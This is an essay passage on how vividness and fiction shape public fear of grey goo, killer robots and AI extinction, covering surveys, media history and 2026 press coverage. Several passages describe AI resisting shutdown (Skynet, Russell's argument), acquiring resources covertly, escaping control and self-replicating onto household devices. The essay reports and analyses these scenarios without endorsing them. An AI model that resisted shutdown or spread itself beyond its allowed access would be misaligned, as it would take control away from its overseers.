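A striking personal story about AI and mental health was less persuasive than two plainer messages on the same theme. In the story, someone says that AI was a good therapist until it "made me doubt what's even real anymore." The other two messages scored about neutral, so the theme's poor score was largely due to this one.

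Longer warnings can change some opinions quickly. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 people a "doomsday" packet of excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and major harms from AI. Afterwards these readers thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less faith in safety testing. The second result is less convincing because the questions about testing were different before and after, which could explain part of the change. The result on whether humans might lose control of AI was inconclusive.

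Another 718 people read neutral articles about AI, which came in two versions. One used phrases that made the systems sound human, such as a reference to how they "think", and the other avoided such phrases. The wording made little or no difference. Overall, Hou and colleagues suggest that what a text says about AI may matter more than its style.

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 people before and after a Harvard event where Soares argued that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Respondents chose a probability range for extinction, or a similarly severe loss of human power, if AI companies went largely unchecked. The median answer rose from the range around 50 per cent to the range around 70 per cent. However, the average rose by only six percentage points and 61 per cent of people gave the same answer both times,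 so the median makes the change look bigger than it was.

Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered theirs and none raised it. The audience had chosen to attend, there was no control group, and some people may have given the answer they thought the speaker wanted. Still, if people respond similarly to explanations of the risk from replicators, a first explanation could change their estimates more than repeating it would.

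Personal relevance may influence people's judgement of a risk more than drama does. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents an AI system that helps people write a story about how a disaster would affect their own lives. One experiment, with 894 people, concerned a cyberattack on satellites, a hazard most people have probably never thought about. Some participants wrote such a story, some read an expert's account of a similar attack, and some used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

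Compared with reading the expert's account, writing the story made the risk feel closer by 0.38 standard deviations. It also raised support for protecting satellites by 0.54 standard deviations, so the average story-writer was more supportive than about 70 per cent of those who had read the account. The effect seemed to come from people feeling that the issue mattered to their own lives, and hardly at all from losing themselves in the story.

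But an earlier experiment on science funding, with 1,007 people, made the subject feel closer by almost the same amount and barely changed what participants wanted the government to do. Their support was only 0.16 standard deviations higher than that of people who read a story about a girl's recovery from cancer, and not clearly different from that of people who wrote about something else. The two experiments measured attitudes differently, which may explain some of the gap. Ashkinaze and colleagues had also expected a larger effect for satellites because they are a less politically divisive subject.

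*AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) reported a similar difficulty with climate change. It tested AI-written letters, presented as if from the future, on parents in the United States. The study found clear limits to what the letters could achieve, even when they increased emotional engagement, and it suggests that making a distant danger feel close may take more than emotional vividness.

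### An experiment on replicators and robots

No well-known experiment compares grey goo with visible robots. The usual comparison mixes together whether people could see the hazard, whether it copies itself, and how vividly someone describes it, so a good experiment would have to separate them.

Four hazards would cover the first two: armed robots, robot factories that build more robot factories, tiny weapons that can only be made in a factory, and microscopic replicators. Each hazard would have a vivid description and a plain one, making eight texts, and each participant would read one at random. A vivid text might follow a family through the disaster, and the plain one would give the same facts in the language of a technical report. All eight would have the same length, death toll, warning time and expert estimate of probability. None would use the name "grey goo", which might remind people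 of science fiction.

The researchers would first have to check with other readers that the vivid texts were equally vivid. Otherwise a dull story about replicators might lose to a good one about robots. They would then measure each kind of reaction separately:

| Reaction | Possible measure |
|---|---|
| Attention | Which of several articles people choose to read next, and what they remember a week later |
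| Estimated probability | Their own estimate that the disaster will happen this century |
| Worry | A rating on the day and another a week later |
| Action | How much of a real $5 bonus they give to a group that works on the hazard |

The experiment would need a few thousand people. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, with the usual 5 per cent limit on false alarms, each group needs about

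n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d².

Detecting a small difference of 0.2 would take 392 people in each group, or 784 altogether. That would be enough to compare visible hazards with invisible ones. Testing whether vivid writing has a larger effect for one kind than for the other would mean comparing two differences, which takes four times as many people, or about 3,100. Hoes and Gilardi recruited between 3,000 and 4,800 people for each of their experiments, so a sample of this size is feasible.

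If people gave less to fight the invisible hazards in both the vivid and the plain versions, that would be good evidence that they neglect what they can't see. If the gap appeared only in the plain versions, vivid descriptions might be enough to close it. The experiment couldn't prove that people underrate the risk from replicators, because nobody knows the true risk. Lichtenstein and colleagues didn't have this problem, since they could check their participants' answers against death statistics.

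Researchers could mark one part of the judgement as right or wrong by asking everyone how much a gram of replicators would weigh after 30 days if its mass doubled every day. People who answered "three kilograms" might well dismiss the danger, and they would not learn the correct figure from reading a vivid story or seeing a machine.

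## How public debate has treated grey goo and killer robots

In the spring of 2003 grey goo reached front pages around the world, although nobody had built such a replicator and one would have been too small to see without a microscope. The coverage suggests that people don't ignore hazards simply because they are hard to see. But headlines are a poor measure of fear, and surveys from the time suggest that grey goo worried few people.

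### From Joy's essay to *Prey*

Joy's essay of April 2000 was mainly a warning about self-replication, but he came to the subject through robots. Kurzweil, whom he met by chance in 1998, gave him a strong argument that intelligent robots might arrive soon. Joy wondered why he hadn't worried about this before, since science fiction is full of disasters like the Borg, *Star Trek*'s hive of half-living, half-robotic creatures. Part of his answer was that people quickly get used to new technology and stop questioning it.

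Joy, who had worked on computer networks for much of the previous 25 years, thought runaway copying there was a nuisance that could at worst take down a network. He expected it to do far more damage in the physical world. He wrote "Oops" after explaining that grey goo could come from a simple laboratory accident.

The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000) said that sensationalists, or perhaps Sun's business rivals, had seized on a passage Joy quoted from Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, about whether people would keep control of machines. That October, Dixon (2000), in *Manifest Technology*, introduced Joy's essay to readers of a New Jersey newspaper under the heading "Star Trek or Terminator?" Joy's own worry was less dramatic. He told an interviewer, Casey Walker, that a disaster could follow from good intentions as well as bad ones, and could start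 as an accident.

In Crichton's novel *Prey* (November 2002), a company develops swarms of tiny flying cameras for the American military. The swarms escape into the Nevada desert, where they reproduce, evolve and start to hunt. Their programmers had modelled the software on predators chasing prey so that the swarms would keep working towards a goal. The fault is a misspecified objective, although few readers would have used that term.

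Crichton also made the hazard visible. A single machine would be too small to see, but a swarm looks like a dark cloud and chases people across the sand. A thriller needs a threat that its characters can run from, and they might not notice a colony doubling in the soil until it was too late. In a 2003 review of the book, the physicist Freeman Dyson pointed out that air resistance would stop such small machines from flying fast enough to catch anyone. The most popular story about replicators made them behave much more like armed robots than like Drexler's "bacteria".

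### The prince's nightmare

Five months after *Prey* appeared, news leaked that the Prince of Wales, now King Charles III, was planning to meet experts on nanotechnology. He had ordered copies of *The Big Down*, a report by ETC Group, which had also campaigned against genetically modified crops. According to the group's *Nanotech and the Precautionary Prince* (2003), only four of the report's 80 pages discussed molecular manufacturing. Its other subjects included the health effects of nanoparticles, job losses and the danger of monopolies.

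The newspapers focused on the four pages. *Scotland on Sunday* reported on 27 April that Charles feared science could kill life on earth. BBC News' *Sainsbury cool on 'nano-nonsense'* (2003) then reported that the science minister, Lord Sainsbury, had played down the idea that grey goo might wipe out the human race. On 29 April the *Guardian* published "Why Charles fears grey goo nightmare".

On 2 May 2003, Times Higher Education printed two different accounts of the prince's views. *IoP invites prince to meet 'grey-goo' experts* (2003) reported that he wanted to discuss "enormous environmental and social risks" and was worried about weak regulation. The paper's editorial, *'Grey-goo' scare stories don't merit new regime* (2003), treated grey goo as his prediction. In June, the science journalist Roger Highfield wrote in the *Spectator* that swarms of nanomachines were the prince's "great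 worry", and added that the idea was the plot of a science-fiction novel (*Small cause for concern*, 2003).

In *An article by HRH The Prince of Wales on nanotechnology*, published in the *Independent on Sunday* in July 2004, the prince wrote that he had never used the expression "grey goo" and did not believe that self-replicating robots would devour the planet. He asked whether risk assessment could keep up with commercial development when only about 5 per cent of the European Union's nanotechnology funding went to environmental, social and ethical questions. He also asked who would own the technology and who would be liable if it did harm.

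These questions are sensible but would make poor headlines. The Independent later wrote that newspapers had been "unanimous in wrongly reporting" grey goo as his main concern, which is only a slight exaggeration. The campaigners used vivid language too. ETC Group's statement on the row warned in its subheading of "green goo", the group's name for the danger from artificial organisms.

### Whether grey goo crowded out duller dangers

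Drexler described the worst case in 1986 because he feared that people would be so taken with the benefits of nanotechnology that they would ignore its dangers. In his view, the scare instead diverted attention from more serious issues, such as strategic competition between countries. By 2004 he wished he had chosen a less "appealingly alliterative" term than "grey goo", and thought that "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication" would have had a lower profile.

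In June 2004, the press release for Drexler and Phoenix's paper on desktop factories was meant to end the grey goo scare. *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* blamed science-fiction writers for focusing on the idea, but its title put grey goo in front of readers again. Drexler complained that the *Sydney Morning Herald* reported him as saying there was nothing to fear from nanotechnology and, two sentences later, as warning that it could produce powerful weapons.

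The official response casts some doubt on his complaint. In June 2003, soon after the headlines, the British government commissioned a study from the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering. Their report of July 2004 found no evidence that anyone would build self-replicating machines in the foreseeable future, and discussed them only in an annex. Its main safety concern was manufactured nanoparticles, which people might breathe in. It recommended that regulators treat them as new chemicals and that laboratories and factories handle them as if they were hazardous. The grey goo scare may therefore have drawn official attention to a more ordinary risk, though the government might have ordered the study anyway.

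Surveys also suggest that the public was not preoccupied with grey goo. When the Royal Society's researchers questioned about 1,000 people in Britain in early 2004, less than a year after grey goo made the front pages, only 29 per cent had heard of nanotechnology, and they were generally positive about it. Some of the others may have heard of grey goo without connecting it with nanotechnology.

In the United States, Michael Cobb and Jane Macoubrie surveyed 1,536 people in 2004 and asked which of five possible risks of nanotechnology was the most important to avoid:

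| Risk | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Losing privacy to tiny surveillance devices | about 32% |
| An arms race | about 24% |
| Breathing in tiny particles that build up in the body | about 19% |
| Economic disruption from the loss of traditional jobs | about 14% |
| The uncontrolled spread of self-replicating robots | about 12% |

Twice as many respondents chose the arms race as chose the replicators, and the arms race is close to Drexler's own main worry. However, more than 80 per cent of respondents had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology, so many must have formed their opinions during the phone call. In a 2008 poll for the Woodrow Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, 49 per cent of American adults had still heard nothing about the subject.

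The public may still have paid too little attention to nanotechnology's less dramatic dangers. In 2007 Dietram Scheufele and colleagues reported that nanotechnology researchers were more worried than the public about pollution and new health problems from the technology. But if people thought too little about nanoparticles, worry about grey goo was probably not the reason.

Drexler's complaint is more convincing when applied to scientists. He wrote that researchers who wanted to separate their fields from grey goo ended up denying his original ideas altogether. If so, the scare did its damage mainly through experts who wanted to avoid being associated with it.

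### Terminator pictures and the fear of looking silly

Researchers on AI risk have had a similar problem with the Terminator. In 2012 a group at Cambridge announced a centre to study threats to human survival, including AI. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Terminator studies and the silliness heuristic* collects headlines about the announcement, such as "'Terminator centre' to open at Cambridge University", which almost always appeared with pictures of red-eyed robot heads.

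The post argues that people quickly dismiss anything that looks silly, and distinguishes four ways in which a warning can do so:

- It seems absurd, or few credible experts support it.
- Believing it would make no practical difference to the listener.
- Taking it seriously would make the listener look foolish.
- Discussing it seems harmful or politically unacceptable.

AI risk also comes to seem silly by association. An editor who needs a picture of automation gone wrong picks the Terminator because everyone knows it, and other editors copy the story. Readers, including other journalists, then start to see AI risk as a subject for people who worry about Terminators, which gives the next editor even more reason to use the picture.

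Bland language might avoid this, but according to the post, its own example, "Reducing the risk of intelligence excursions", would interest nobody, including the people who award grants. Drexler's alternative to "grey goo" would have had the same problem. The post's preferred approach is to build up slowly from claims that people already accept, although by its own account this could take a lifetime.

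A reply to the post considers when a silly-sounding risk is small enough to ignore. With seven billion people alive, a risk that could kill everyone would cause less than one expected death a year if its annual probability were below one in seven billion. But nobody can be that confident based on one argument. If each argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong, three independent arguments still leave a one in a billion chance that all of them are wrong, so a fourth is needed to get below the threshold. People who ridicule grey goo rarely offer four independent reasons for thinking it impossible.

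The post isn't based on an experiment, but it describes how a famous story can make people take a danger less seriously, an effect that the usual account of vividness leaves out.

### Charismatic threats

In *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, Agar and Vilaça (2025) argue that people may worry too much about Skynet, the AI system that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films, and too little about climate change. They borrow the idea of charisma from the sociologist Max Weber, who used it for leaders whose followers treat them as having exceptional powers. They compare threats like Skynet to what conservationists call charismatic species, such as the Siberian tiger, which gets far more public sympathy than the sandy blind mole-rat, though both are endangered.

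Their most useful distinction is between intrinsic and extrinsic causes of worry. An intrinsic cause supplies evidence, as a new scientific report that warming is speeding up does. A film with attractive actors is an extrinsic cause if it makes people worry more without telling them anything new. Extrinsic causes don't always mislead, because if people worried too little to begin with, a film could bring their concern closer to the right level.

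To show that superintelligent AI gets too much worry, Agar and Vilaça therefore need to estimate how much it deserves, which they explicitly decline to do. They also rely on the idea of a finite pool of worry, for which the evidence is weak. Climate change has hardly lacked attention compared with AI. Governments signed a climate treaty in 1992 and have held a summit almost every year since 1995, while fears of an AI like Skynet, which first appeared on screen in 1984, have not led to a treaty.

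A blogger who writes as skluug draws the opposite lesson from that record. Skluug argues that one of the most famous threats in fiction is also among the most neglected in reality because the people who warn about AI keep insisting that it is nothing like *The Terminator*. For example, the journalist Kelsey Piper dismissed the idea of robots that develop "a deep loathing for humanity", and Yudkowsky complained about journalists who put the Terminator on every article.

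In the Terminator films, Skynet attacks people because it decides they are a threat, not because it hates them, and in the second film it fights back when they try to shut it down. This is very close to Russell's argument about shutdown. Skluug argues that the films and real warnings about AI share the same basic worry, that people may build machines that are more powerful than they are and do not share their goals. Denying the resemblance is misleading, and it may backfire when the speaker then describes something that sounds just like the film.

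Skluug is right about Skynet's motive, and concedes that the time travel is ridiculous and that real superintelligence might be worse than the film's version. But journalists seldom illustrate the motive. Instead, they print a picture of a metal skeleton with a gun. Someone who learned about AI risk from that picture might watch for robot soldiers and not worry about an AI system that was quietly acquiring computers or factories.

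### Boring apocalypses

Some disasters would make a bad film whoever directed it. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, argue that research on human extinction concentrates too much on single, spectacular events. They break risk down as

risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure.

The hazard is the outside danger, vulnerability is a weakness that makes people more likely to succumb to it, and exposure is how far the two meet. If a replicator ate only tyres, it would be the hazard, a city's dependence on lorries for food would be a vulnerability, and exposure would depend on how many people lived in such cities. Nobody has numbers for them, but the formula multiplies the three, which implies that halving the vulnerability, perhaps by storing food, would reduce the risk as much as halving the hazard. The stored food would also help in a war or a pandemic.

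Some vulnerabilities come from human nature or from living on one planet, and others from neglect, badly designed policies or someone's deliberate choice. A safeguard can also create new dangers. AI surveillance might catch a person building a pathogen, but it could also help a dictator find opponents, or reveal the position of nuclear weapons that a country relied on keeping hidden.

Liu and colleagues attribute neglect to how researchers and politicians approach risk, more than to the dullness suggested by the word "boring" in their title. Researchers look for a short chain of causes from one event to extinction, so they miss harm that builds up through several systems. Politicians prefer a simple technical fix, which lets them claim to have dealt with the problem and avoid more expensive changes.

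The millennium bug was a dull hazard that people did not neglect. Programmers had stored years as two digits, so some computers would read 2000 as 1900. This was a specification error, much like a wrong number in a replicator's counter. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs. They had a fixed deadline, and each organisation knew which computers were its own and who would sue if they failed. The press also ran many stories about falling aeroplanes, so the case doesn't prove that a hazard can get attention without vivid stories.

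People could neglect the danger of a replicator with a badly defined feedstock even if everyone found the subject fascinating, because they would have no deadline for dealing with it and its victims might have no connection with its makers. If a regulator had a duty to check feedstock specifications, it would hardly matter that the public found them dull.

### Doomsday in the 2026 press

By September 2026, warnings about extinction had become routine news. ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), an Associated Press guide for general readers, discusses nuclear war, engineered diseases and AI systems that act without authorisation. It also mentions a thought experiment in which an AI turns the whole Earth into paper-clip factories, which is probably the closest that such guides come to a replicator with a misspecified objective. The guide is illustrated with a photograph of robots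 at a trade fair in Beijing, although two of its scenarios, nuclear war and engineered diseases, do not require robots.

The guide is fairly careful. It cites a report from the research organisation RAND, which concluded that safeguards in the control systems of nuclear weapons currently prevent AI from causing their use. It also quotes Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council and considers the doomsday arguments "sci-fi". Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic in protest at how AI companies were behaving, admitted he found it very difficult to convey specific scenarios. Anyone giving such a warning faces this difficulty. A detailed story is easier to picture than a general danger, but each added detail makes it less likely to come true and gives critics something else to mock.

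Many sceptics thought the warnings were good for business. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that talk of extinction advertises the technology's extraordinary power. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), illustrated with a picture of Arnold Schwarzenegger in *Terminator 2*, adds that this "extinction fantasy" distracts from damage AI is already doing.

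The science writer Philip Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, makes a complaint much like Drexler's, though Drexler believed in the technology he was defending. In a second article, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball calls the danger a story "imposed by the AI industry itself". AI companies do repeat the story, but they did not invent it. In 1960 Wiener warned about machines with the wrong purpose, and Joy's essay also came out long before OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

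ifeng's *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026) reports a more balanced discussion among editors at the technology site TechCrunch. Kirsten Korosec suggested that stories of models escaping control might work as a boast about the models' abilities even when the fear behind them was sincere. Sean O'Kane replied that the recent incidents did not look like polished marketing, since they made the companies seem unable to control their own models. Anthony Ha worried that talk of extinction could draw attention away from jobs, energy use and the climate, but noted that Coxon had given up his career at the company over his opinion.

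A commercial motive doesn't make a warning false, however, and Hoes and Gilardi's experiments give the complaint about distraction little support.

### How a slime mould became a hacker

Coverage of Anthropic's October study shows how headlines can change a careful claim. Zhou and Freeman wrote only that small models "may be months away" from being able to replicate on household devices, and acknowledged that they had simplified their tests.

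Some outlets stayed close to Anthropic's warning. KSL's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* (2026) is accurate. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns AI 'Worms' Could Soon Spread on Their Own* (2026) uses the more vivid word "worms", but its summary includes the caveat that current systems are unreliable.

The most striking image was in Wright's headline, which had AI feeding on smart devices like a "digital slime mold". The article explains that the phrase came from Anthropic's own post and that nobody had built such a thing. The comparison is quite good, because a slime mould spreads slowly and has no brain, and the replicator in the study would also be slow and have no central off switch. "Feed on" is less accurate, because an infected television could keep working.

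Coverage in some other countries made bigger claims. In the Russian newspaper *Izvestia*, Kurbanova (2026), in *Искусственный рассадник*, asked how "digital mould" might get into the home. The Greek journalist Dimitrios Amprazis (2026), in *Δεν μπορούμε να «τραβήξουμε την πρίζα»*, claimed that AI was learning to hack smart televisions to stay alive, which added a survival motive like Skynet's to the image of a spreading mould. The study hardly tested hacking, and it instructed the models to spread, so it could not show that they had such a motive.

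The headline of InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект навчився сам поширюватися між смарт-телевізорами та роботами-пилососами* (2026) states that AI has already learned to spread between televisions and robot vacuum cleaners. The article itself is much more measured. It explains that the researchers deliberately left out the step of breaking into devices. It also reports that a network of more than two million infected devices would have only about as much computing power as 40 specialised AI chips, and that internet providers once cleaned up 92 per cent of a Mirai network in 14 days.

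Some of the coverage was calmer. Bonifacic (2026), in *What Happens When AI Starts Self-Replicating?*, calls the threat less novel than it seems. Live Science reported in its headline on the earlier Palisade experiments that experts thought it was too soon to panic. One of them was more worried about criminals using AI agents for ordinary cybercrime than about a model "roaming the internet like a digital organism".

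### Why these histories cannot establish causes

The name "grey goo" dates from 1986, but the subject reached the front pages only in 2003, after Michael Crichton's bestselling novel *Prey* and with Prince Charles involved, so the name alone probably doesn't explain its fame. Britain had also just been through a long public fight over genetically modified food, in which Prince Charles had taken part. The name, the novel, the prince's involvement and the food dispute may all have mattered, but because they coincided, nobody can tell how much each contributed.

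Fame may also lead to vivid stories, rather than the reverse. Once a danger is famous, novelists write about it and journalists invent names for it, so famous dangers would tend to have vivid stories even if vividness had not helped make them famous. A history of scares also includes only the dangers that somebody noticed. It omits dull hazards that everyone ignored and vivid ones that failed to catch on, because neither made headlines.

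In 1992 a NASA committee proposed a survey to find asteroids that might hit the Earth, and in 1994 astronomers watched a comet hit Jupiter, which was real evidence that such collisions happen. NASA committed itself to finding most of the large ones in 1998, the year the films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* came out. Skluug quotes Ord's view that these films helped to win support for tracking asteroids. That is plausible, but the timing can easily mislead, because the proposal and the comet came first. Fiction may also have helped less directly, since the committee took the survey's name, Spaceguard, from a 1973 novel by Arthur C. Clarke.

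Stronger evidence would come from listing hazards before anyone knew which would become famous, rating how vivid each one was, and then tracking its press coverage and funding for some years. News sites could quickly test the narrower question of whether vivid wording attracts more clicks, because many already show readers different headlines at random. If half the readers saw "digital slime mold" and the rest saw a plain headline on the same article, the difference in clicks would measure the effect of the wording. It would not show whether readers who clicked became worried or took precautions, such as changing the password on their television box.
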